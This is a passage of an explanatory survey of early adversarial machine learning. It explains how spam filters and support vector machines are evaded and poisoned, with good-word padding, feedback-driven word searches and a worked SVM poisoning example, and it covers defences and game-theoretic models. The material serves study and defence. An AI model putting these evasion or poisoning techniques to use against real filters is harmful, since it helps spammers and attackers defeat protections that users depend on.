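# Early attacks on learned classifiers: spam filters, support vector machines and adversarial games

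## Learned classifiers, support vector machines and the ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning studies how learning algorithms behave when someone deliberately manipulates their data. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), dates its start to 2004. Newcomers often date it to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks for object recognition misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and still leave it readable. Spam was the first testing ground, and researchers soon turned to detectors of network intrusions and malicious files. Most of the classifiers they attacked in those years were simple enough to write out as a formula, so a reader can follow the attacks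 step by step.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. A learned classifier takes its rule from labelled examples. The designer collects n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a list of numbers describing a message (its features) and yᵢ is the label, here +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate. A common choice for email is one feature per word of a fixed vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise. These features don't record word order, so "China sues France" and "France sues China", an example from the textbook chapter *Vector space classification* (2009), become the same list of numbers.

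Training means searching a family of possible rules for the one that does best on the examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual recipe as

minimise over f: Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λρ(f)

The loss ℓ penalises each bad answer, ρ grows with the complexity of the rule, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, a sufficiently flexible rule could memorise its examples. A trained filter can still make two kinds of error: blocking a legitimate message (a false positive) or letting a spam message through (a false negative).

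Low error on old examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. The argument that it does relies on stationarity, the assumption that the training data and later data come from the same probability distribution. Cross-validation, a standard way of estimating accuracy, relies on it too. The designer trains on part of the collected data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with other splits, so every test message comes from the same pool as the training messages.

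A spammer has no reason to send mail that resembles the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". The filter has a weight for the ordinary spelling and none for the new one, and cross-validation on last month's mail would not have revealed this weakness. Data also drift for innocent reasons, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage.

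### Linear classifiers and log-odds

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It classifies a message as spam if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > b, or w·x > b for short. The points where the sum equals the threshold form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more than three.

Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, looks like something else at first. It estimates how often each word occurs in each class, treats the words of a message as independent of one another, and multiplies the probabilities. But Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* shows that taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a class c, its complement c̄ and a document d made up of the words t₁, t₂ and so on, the log-odds are

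log [P(c|d) / P(c̄|d)] = log [P(c) / P(c̄)] + Σₖ log [P(tₖ|c) / P(tₖ|c̄)]

Each word thus has a fixed weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The remaining term, with its sign reversed, is the threshold. Using natural logarithms, a word ten times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of about 2.3, and a word ten times as frequent in legitimate mail has a weight of about −2.3, so the two cancel if a message contains both.

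The same page has a worked example of a classifier that decides whether a news story is about interest rates. The weights include 0.67 for "rate", 0.46 for "discount", −0.71 for "dlrs" (dollars) and −0.35 for "world", and the threshold is 0. A document consisting of those four words scores 0.07 and falls inside the category. Adding the word "group", which has a weight of −0.24, lowers the score to −0.17 and puts the document outside the category, even though it still contains the original four words. Spammers rely on the same arithmetic when they pad a message with good words, which are words that make a filter more likely to treat it as legitimate.

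### The soft-margin support vector machine

If one line separates two classes of points, infinitely many do. A support vector machine, or SVM, uses the line that runs down the middle of the widest empty band between the classes. The width of this band is called the margin. The usual argument for a wide margin is that points near the boundary are doubtful cases, and that a slight variation in a document will not flip its class if the margin is wide. This protects only against slight variations of the training points, though, and a spammer can rewrite half the message.

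Real classes overlap, so that no empty band exists. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with this by allowing some points to violate the margin at a price. In the notation that later became standard, the soft-margin SVM solves the following problem, known as the primal:

minimise over w, b and ξ: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The offset b now stands on the same side as the weights, and the class of a new input is the sign of w·x + b. Because the margin equals 2/|w|, keeping w small keeps the band wide. The slack variable ξᵢ measures how far point i falls short of the margin, and at the optimum it is as small as the constraints permit:

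ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

This quantity, the hinge loss, is zero for a point on or beyond the margin on its correct side, and otherwise grows linearly with the point's distance from that margin. The SVM is therefore an instance of the general recipe above, with the hinge loss as ℓ and the squared length of w as the penalty on complexity. A large C penalizes violations heavily and pushes the boundary towards fitting every example, while a small C keeps the margin wide and lets a few odd points fall inside it.

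Solvers often work on an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one variable αᵢ for each training point, called a multiplier:

minimise over α: ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i

The weights follow from the multipliers as w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, so αᵢ measures how strongly point i influences the boundary, and C limits that influence.

The multipliers sort the training points into three kinds. Those with αᵢ = 0 lie beyond the margin on their own side, and the designer could delete them all without moving the boundary; Biggio and colleagues call them non-support vectors. A support vector, in their usage, has a multiplier strictly between 0 and C and lies exactly on the margin. An error vector has αᵢ = C. It violates the margin and may even lie on the wrong side of the boundary. (Many textbooks are looser and call every point with a nonzero multiplier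 a support vector.)

The textbook chapter *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents* (2009) illustrates this with three points in the plane, (1, 1) and (2, 0) in class −1 and (2, 3) in class +1. The shortest line between the classes runs from (1, 1) to (2, 3), and the best boundary crosses it at a right angle halfway along. This gives w = (2/5, 4/5), b = −11/5 and a margin of √5, about 2.24. The score w·x + b is −1 at (1, 1) and +1 at (2, 3), so both points lie on the margin, each with a multiplier of 2/5. The score at (2, 0) is −1.4, so that point is beyond the margin and its multiplier is 0.

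Suppose an attacker now adds a fourth training point, (2, 2) with the label −1. Under the old boundary it scores 0.2, which is on the wrong side for its label, and its hinge loss is 1.2. If C is 2 or more, retraining gives w = (0, 2) and b = −5. The boundary becomes the horizontal line x₂ = 2.5, and the margin shrinks to 1. The new point and (2, 3) now determine the boundary, each with a multiplier of 2, and (1, 1) no longer affects it. An input at (4, 2), which used to score +1, now scores −1, so if +1 stands for malicious, the classifier now lets that input through.

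With C = 1, the optimal w is (0, 1) and the margin is 2. The points (2, 2) and (2, 3) both have multipliers at the ceiling, C, and their hinge losses add up to 1. The ceiling limits the damage to the margin, but one added point still rotates the boundary.

### Kernels

Some classes cannot be separated well by a straight line. Ventura (2009), in the teaching note *SVM Example*, places four points of one class at (±2, ±2) and four of the other at (±1, ±1), so that one square surrounds the other and no line can separate them. He then gives each point a third coordinate, (x₁² + x₂² − 5)/3, which equals 1 for every outer point and −1 for every inner one, so a plane can now separate the classes. In the original two dimensions, that boundary is a circle of radius √5.

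An SVM can use such extra coordinates without computing them. In the dual, the training inputs appear only in the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ. A kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a similarity function equal to the dot product the two points would have in the larger space, and the solver uses it in place of xᵢ·xⱼ. The class of a new input x is then the sign of Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. Cortes and Vapnik, who credit the idea to a 1992 paper by Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, say that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 over 200 input features may require a space of a billion dimensions. The polynomial kernel (u·v + 1)ᵈ needs only one dot product and one power. Another common choice is the radial basis function kernel, exp(−γ|u − v|²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

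Kernels also change the attacker's problem. A linear classifier's weights give a single most damaging direction of change for all inputs. When a kernel makes the boundary curved, that direction depends on where the input lies, so the attacker has to recompute it at each step.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input after training so that the classifier misjudges it; in a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. This distinction is one of three axes along which a group at Berkeley classified attacks, in a taxonomy that much of the later literature adopted. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the taxonomy with a network intrusion detector as the running example, and four years later members of the same group applied it to spam filters.

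Poisoning and evasion differ in their influence on training. The Berkeley terms are causative, for attacks that affect training, and exploratory, for attacks that do not. Exploratory is slightly broader than evasion because it also covers probing a classifier just to learn about it. In the spam example of Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot tell the two texts apart. If it retrains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it may later let the pitch through. In an exploratory attack, the spammer would instead replace tell-tale words with rarer synonyms and leave the training data untouched.

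The security violation is the kind of error that the attacker wants. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants false negatives, such as spam in the inbox. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the filter useless or harmful to its owner. For example, an attacker sends spam full of words common in ordinary mail, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail. The definition of an availability attack has changed slightly. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined it as causing so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes unusable, while the 2010 version defines it as denial of service, usually through false positives.

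An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A spammer who must get one particular advertisement through the filter has a much harder task than a spammer with a hundred variants of it who needs any of them to get through. Barreno and colleagues treat this axis, more than the others, as a continuous range.

Combining the two ends of each axis gives eight classes of attack, which the literature covers unevenly. Exploratory availability attacks on learning systems are scarce. In the spam example, the attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. This hardly involves the filter. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot touch the training data has simpler methods available. Huang, Joseph and colleagues later extended the taxonomy in *Adversarial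 Machine Learning*. Accounts that build on theirs list privacy violations alongside those of integrity and availability. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A designer can use the taxonomy to decide what kind of attack to consider, but simulating one also requires specifying what the attacker is trying to maximise and what means the attacker has. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) incorporated these specifications into a three-part model in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014.

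The attacker's goal is a function to optimise. An evader could stop as soon as the classifier's score drops below the threshold, but the defender could counter this by lowering the threshold slightly, though this would cause some extra false positives. In their work on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible, so that the classifier accepts the malicious input with high confidence.

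Knowledge has five components:

- the training data
- the features
- the learning algorithm
- the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear filter
- feedback, meaning the labels that the running classifier returns for inputs the attacker submits

With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows the trained classifier itself. With limited knowledge, the attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm but has neither the original data nor the weights. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate to stand in for the hidden classifier, and prepare the attack on the surrogate. Biggio and Roli later matched these settings to the terms white-box and gray-box. They added a black-box setting for attackers with almost no inside knowledge, but warned against taking the label literally, because even a black-box attacker must have some idea of which features count. For example,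 padding a malicious program with code that never runs does not help it evade a detector that monitors the program's behaviour.

Experimenters tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, assumes an attacker who knows both the algorithm and the training data. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic but justifies it as a worst-case analysis, and notes that a real attacker could use a surrogate data set instead. One security argument for the assumption is that a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the secret gets out. But a perfect-knowledge experiment measures how much damage an attack could do, which is little guide to the damage in practice.

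Capability covers whether the attacker can change the training data, the test data or both, whether they can change the class proportions, how many examples they can alter, and which features they can modify and within what limits. The limits depend on the application. A spammer can add words freely but still has to sell something, and someone who writes a malicious file has to keep it working. Many disputes about whether an attack is realistic are about the attacker's capability. The four-point example above relied on the unstated assumption that the attacker can choose the label of a training point, which is impossible if the defender labels all training data carefully by hand.

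### Reacting to attacks and simulating them

For most of its history, spam filtering was reactive. Spammers found a trick, designers studied the new messages and retrained the filter or added features, and spammers looked for another trick. Image spam is the standard example. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text in attached images, where text-based filters could not read it. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise, which defeated both, and researchers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam declined after 2007, but it is unclear whether the classifiers caused the decline. Biggio and colleagues point out that image spam also took longer to make and more bandwidth to send.

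In the alternative, which Biggio and Roli call proactive, the designer plays the attacker before deployment. The designer specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, computes the best attack under those assumptions, adds the resulting examples to the training or test data, and measures how far performance falls. The designer then repeats this with stronger attackers. The results can reverse a choice between two classifiers. In Biggio and Roli's hypothetical example, the classifier that is more accurate on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so a designer who expects attacks should prefer the other.

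Simulation does not cover attackers the designer failed to imagine. Its advocates claim only that it slows the arms race, because an attacker needs more time and skill to find a weakness the designer has not already tested. That is plausible, but the length of the delay depends on how closely the assumed attacker resembles the real one.

Computing the best attack, or the best defence against it, means solving an optimisation problem that involves both attacker and defender. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses how to generate data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone but can choose inputs based on the trained classifier, whereas in a causative attack the attacker influences the training data too. Later researchers also studied games in which neither side moves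 first. The usual solution to these is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

In a min-max problem, one player chooses first to keep a loss as small as possible, knowing that an opponent will then make it as large as the rules allow. A defender faces this problem when choosing the weights w that best withstand the worst permitted edit δ to each message x. The defender minimises over w the maximum over δ of the loss L(w, x + δ).

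Poisoning an SVM is a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation problem that contains the solution of another optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the training point that most increases the error of the trained classifier. Since that classifier is the solution of the SVM problem on data that include the point, each new candidate changes the training problem.

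## Adding innocent words to spam

Statistical spam filters spread quickly after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam*, an essay on how to build one. By December more than 30 were available, and Graham (2002) argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that spammers would find them hard to trick. To evade a filter, a spammer can use fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. Graham thought spammers could not do the second effectively, because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and family and the terms they use at work. These differ for each recipient, and the spammer has no way of knowing them.

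Graham's filter gives each word a spam probability, based on how often the word occurs in the user's spam and in the user's other mail. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. The filter then takes the fifteen words of a new message whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and computes

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

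This is naive Bayes restricted to fifteen words. Each word adds log[p/(1 − p)] to the log-odds, so "cash" adds about 3.5 and a word with a probability of 0.5 adds nothing. A spammer therefore can't outweigh "viagra" by adding "onion" and other neutral words, however many there are. Only words that are much more common in the recipient's legitimate mail than in spam can outweigh it.

An early critic disagreed in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an essay on the blog jerf.org. He predicted that spammers would train their own Bayesian filters on the millions of messages available online and use them to write mail that got through, and that personal vocabularies would not prevent this. At first Graham seemed to be right. By August 2003 spammers were inserting random dictionary words and passages from books and news articles, but Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter still caught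 over 99.7% of spam. The pasted passages didn't look like spam, but they didn't resemble his own mail enough to get the spam through.

### Feedback from one inbox

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, attacked his own program in two ways and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message. According to his later account, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

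In the second attack, each message contained a web bug, a small image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message, so the sender could tell which messages had arrived. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

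These words apparently included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled readers of a press report about the experiment. Tim Peters (2004), a SpamBayes developer, suggested in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Graham was right that the best words are personal, but wrong that a spammer cannot discover them. However, sending 10,000 test messages to each recipient is impractical for anyone who mails millions of people.

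Spammers also had easier ways to learn about a recipient. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) wrote that he had tried the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely innocent, and he considered the method practical, although it worked less well than the web bug. Peters had occasionally seen spam that posed as a reply to the recipient's post on a public mailing list and quoted the original in full. Such a message will almost certainly get through, but it is more likely to annoy the recipient than to sell anything.

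Graham-Cumming proposed cutting off the spammer's feedback. A mail program can block remote images, which disables the web bug, and a mail server can withhold error messages and non-delivery reports. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a change in Windows XP Service Pack 2 that made Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book. Cutting off feedback protects a personal filter better than a shared one, because when a provider runs the same filter for all its customers, a spammer can open an account and see what arrives.

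### Common English words against two filters

In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested padding spam with words chosen without feedback from the filter. They tried random dictionary words and, because most of those are obscure, also common English words, after removing a few that sounded like spam. They trained two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones from public collections. Then they took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, which both filters recognised as spam, and made 1,000 padded versions for each number of added words.

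CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later summarised this by saying that 50 common words were enough to beat SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as a success for the spammer. Wittel and Wu also added the original advertisement to the training data, but 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed as legitimate.

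The SpamBayes developers were sceptical. In the mailing list thread *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Kenny Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test message had lost almost all its headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Real spam has many more headers, which the filter uses as evidence. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 legitimate messages from a public archive contain many more common words than one person's mail. Tony Meyer (2004) shared the concern about headers and objected to training on spam and legitimate mail from different collections.

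When Meyer reran the test with the filter trained on public mail, it failed again, classifying 781 of 1,000 messages as legitimate after 100 common words were added. When he trained it on his own mail, it classified none as legitimate, however many words were added, although it marked many as "unsure". Under two other training schemes, the filter marked more messages as spam with 400 added words than with 100. Meyer used the same nearly headerless advertisement throughout, so the missing headers cannot be the whole explanation. The training mail made the difference, which is consistent with Graham's argument.

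### Good words for a shared filter

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two global filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. Personal filters were not the obvious choice because Hotmail had too many users and too few labelled messages from each. Lowd and Meek tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. Both filters were linear classifiers. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

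To compare the two, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 then provides 1% of the reduction needed to get that message through. An attacker whose good words all have a weight of −0.02 needs 50 of them. Ten words at −0.05 plus 25 at −0.02 would work too, since their weights also sum to −1. A more blatant message that scores 1.5 above the threshold would need 75 words at −0.02. Any list whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the currently blocked spam through the filter, because half of it scores no higher than the median message.

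Lowd and Meek first considered passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess. They tried three kinds of word list:

- random words from a dictionary
- the most frequent words in ordinary English, taken from 1987 Reuters articles, written English, spoken English or 1992 Usenet posts
- words with the highest ratio of frequency in one of those collections to frequency in a public archive of spam

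The random words made the spam easier to detect. Their average weight was positive, so about 132 of them would push the median spam message from 1 to 2 above the naive Bayes threshold. In 2003, Graham had expected random words to be roughly neutral, but spammers had since used them heavily. Anthony Baxter, another SpamBayes developer, said in a news report circulated by the Information Security News mailing list that at least half the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Spam also made up most email by then. An obscure word in the training data was therefore more likely to come from padded spam than from legitimate email, and the filters learned to count it as evidence of spam.

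The other two lists did better. This table gives the number of words that would release the median spam message:

| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words: naive Bayes | Frequent words: maximum entropy | Ratio to spam: naive Bayes | Ratio to spam: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
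| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Frequent words are of limited use because they are frequent in spam too. Dividing a word's frequency in legitimate text by its frequency in spam removes such words, and is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights. Lists ranked by this ratio produced Lowd and Meek's main result, that adding 150 words or fewer gets half of blocked spam past either the naive Bayes or the maximum entropy filter without feedback. This assumes that the attacker picks the right source for the words, but the best source against naive Bayes was the worst against maximum entropy. The word counts are also extrapolated from typical weights, and some exceed the length of the list.

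### Searching for words across the boundary

An attacker who can send test messages and see the verdicts doesn't need to guess which words work. Lowd and Meek's active attacks start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker removes words from the accepted message one at a time, then adds words from the blocked one, until the verdict changes to spam. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the filter's decision boundary. Both are usually very close to it, so the attacker can use them to detect even small effects of other words.

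Suppose the barely-spam message scores 0.02 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.05 makes it legitimate, so the attacker knows the word is good. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 leaves it as spam. The simpler algorithm, First-N, tries dictionary words this way until it has found as many good words as the attacker wants. It can fail if the last word in the search had a very large weight, because the barely-spam message may then be too far above the threshold for any one word to make it legitimate. The attacker can then start again from another pair.

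First-N finds good words but cannot rank them. The second algorithm, Best-N, also finds spammy words by adding words to the barely legitimate message and noting which ones get it blocked. It then adds these spammy words to the barely-spam message to test which good words are stronger. If a spammy word with a weight of 0.06 raises that message's score to 0.08, a good word at −0.09 can still release it, but one at −0.05 no longer can. Each spammy word thus divides the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group is too large for the final list, the algorithm discards the weaker group and continues with the stronger one. Otherwise, it keeps the whole stronger group and fills the remaining places from the weaker one.

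Against naive Bayes, First-N reduced the number of added words needed to get the median spam message past the filter from 112 to 59, using about 3,100 test messages. Best-N reduced it to 29 but used about 62,000. Against maximum entropy, First-N needed 20 words and about 4,300 test messages, while Best-N needed 9 words and about 69,000. Whether the extra test messages are worthwhile depends on how many people the spam can reach. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

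The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives, but it was much easier to beat when the attacker had feedback from the filter. The average good word had nearly the same weight in both filters, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy. The strongest good word, however, had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy, and two words with a weight of −0.63 would get the median spam message past the filter. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, from the word's frequency in each class. Maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, and it can give one word a very large weight if that helps classify messages the other words leave in doubt. These large weights improve accuracy on ordinary mail and rarely help an attacker who guesses, but an attacker who searches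 using feedback finds the words that have them.

A stronger penalty on large weights, the second term in the general training recipe, makes these attacks harder. When Lowd and Meek made the penalty ten times as strong, the attacks on the maximum entropy filter needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that an even stronger penalty would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

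### Retraining the filter

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found most of them weak. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the attacker could search the web for paragraphs rich in good words, or use a language model to generate sentences containing them. A filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose. The attacker would then repeat each test and average the results, and the errors would affect ordinary users.

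Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They split the test mail into two halves and attacked the spam in both, adding words at random from a list of 1,000 until a message passed or had 100 extra words. Before retraining, the attack cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% with the First-N list and 87% with the Best-N list. Either list cut the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99%. They then added the first half, correctly labelled, to the training data, duplicating it to give it extra weight. On the second half, both retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before, and sometimes slightly more.

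The attacker in this experiment did not look for new words after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also requires someone to label the padded messages as spam, and each round makes the filter associate more ordinary words with spam, which leaves it open to availability attacks.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

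Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, looked for a filter that would withstand padding without having seen it in training. Good words work against a linear filter because they offset the bad ones. Jorgensen and colleagues divided each message into parts and treated the message as spam if at least one part was spam. The probability that a message is legitimate is then the product of the probabilities that its parts are. If a message has two parts whose probabilities of being legitimate are 0.05 and 0.90, its own probability is 0.045. Padding that increases the second part's probability to 0.99 raises the message's probability only to about 0.05.

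Splitting a message works only if the padding and the sales pitch end up in different parts. The simplest of the four methods cuts the message in half. Another method, split-term, sorts the words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups according to their frequencies in the training mail, regardless of where they appear in the message. The remaining two compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

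They tested the methods on 36,674 messages in chronological order, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batches, and set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. Without added words, an SVM caught 98.4% of spam and split-term caught 96.3%. With 500 added words, the SVM caught 53.1% and split-term caught 92.7%. Naive Bayes fell to 50.0%, about what one would expect if nearly every padded message got through. Cutting messages in half caught 67.3% of spam when the good words were at the end, but only 50.6% when the attacker scattered them through the text.

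A filter could go further and ignore innocent words altogether. When Jorgensen and colleagues tried this, padding had no effect, but the filter never caught more than about 76% of spam. Innocent words are useful evidence, and split-term keeps some of it, which leaves the filter somewhat open to attack. When the attacker knew the training data and the filter's vocabulary, and added every good word in that vocabulary to every spam message, split-term's detection rate fell to 74.3%, compared with 3.4% for the SVM. More than a fifth of the messages split-term blocked were now legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues regarded all the filters as defeated at that point, though they thought no real spammer would know so much. They also did not test disguised spellings, and split-term can put a word in the spammy group only if it recognises it.

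## Classification as a game between spam filter and spammer

Retraining a filter helps only after the padded messages have arrived. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to anticipate the spammer by computing the best disguise for each spam message and building a filter to detect messages disguised that way. They used game theory to model classification as a game between two players, each with a set of possible actions and a payoff for every combination of both players' actions.

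### Payoffs and costs

In this game, the defender chooses a classifier C that assigns every possible message to a class. The spammer chooses a disguise A that turns each spam message x into A(x), which may be x itself. The spammer cannot alter other people's legitimate mail.

The defender receives a payoff U_C(c, y) when the filter answers c and the true class is y. In the experiments this was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for a blocked legitimate one. The defender may also pay to measure features, which costs almost nothing in spam filtering. The spammer received 20 for each spam message that got through and 0 otherwise, and paid W(x, x′) to change x into x′, the sum of the costs of the individual changes. If P(x, y) is the probability of a message x of class y before any disguise, the expected payoffs are

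defender: Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured]

spammer: Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The defender's and the spammer's interests are not exactly opposed, because a false alarm hurts the defender without helping the spammer, and disguising a message takes the spammer effort without benefiting the defender.

The penalties for false alarms are high because, as Fawcett (2003) points out in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, a missed spam message merely irritates the user, while a blocked legitimate one may be important and may vanish without trace. The higher the penalty, the more likely a message must be spam before the filter should block it. At a penalty of 10, the odds that it is spam must exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. At a penalty of 1,000, the probability must exceed 99.8%.

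### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A small invented game shows what this requires. Suppose a linguistics mailing list receives 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones, and that some of them contain a certain sales pitch:

| | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch alone | 2,000 | 10 |
| Pitch with the word "linguistics" | 10 | 20 |

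With a threshold of 5.5 to 1, the best filter blocks the pitch alone and passes the pitch when it includes the word "linguistics". The spammer can then gain 20, minus 1 for the change, by adding the word. Once all 2,000 messages contain it, the best filter blocks the padded pitch and passes the pitch alone, which now occurs only in legitimate mail. The spammer's best response is to stop padding, which restarts the cycle, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

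The game has an equilibrium if both sides randomise. The spammer adds the word to 5% of the 2,000 messages, and the filter blocks every unpadded pitch but lets a random 5% of the padded ones through. The padded pitch now occurs in 110 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, a ratio of 5.5 to 1, at which the filter does equally well by blocking or passing it. Padding a message reduces the spammer's payoff by 1 and adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, so the spammer has no reason to pad more or less often. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, neither side randomises. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a similar small example in which the attacker flips a coin to decide which way to move a point.

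Such calculations are infeasible in general for real filters. If each of n words can be present or absent, 2ⁿ messages are possible. A filter can put each message in either class, so 2 to the power 2ⁿ filters are possible. For ten words, that number has 309 digits. The best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew of took time exponential in the number of actions. They identified an easier case, in which each change of one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible, but even there the players would need to know the exact probability of every possible message.

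Dalvi and colleagues also doubted that an equilibrium would be much use. An equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic for spammers. Standard game theory gives no guidance when the opponent plays suboptimally. They left open whether equilibria exist in general and what form they take. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) later gave an algorithm that computes all the equilibria of one such game.) Instead, they studied one move by each side. The defender trains naive Bayes on untampered mail, the spammer finds the best disguise against that filter, and the defender finds the best reply to the disguise.

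### The cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes adds up one log-odds weight per feature, so the effect of a change on the score does not depend on what else the spammer changes. Suppose a message scores above the threshold by an amount called the gap. Changing feature i to the value j lowers the score by gᵢⱼ and costs wᵢⱼ. Let δᵢⱼ be 1 if the spammer makes this change and 0 if not. The spammer's problem is

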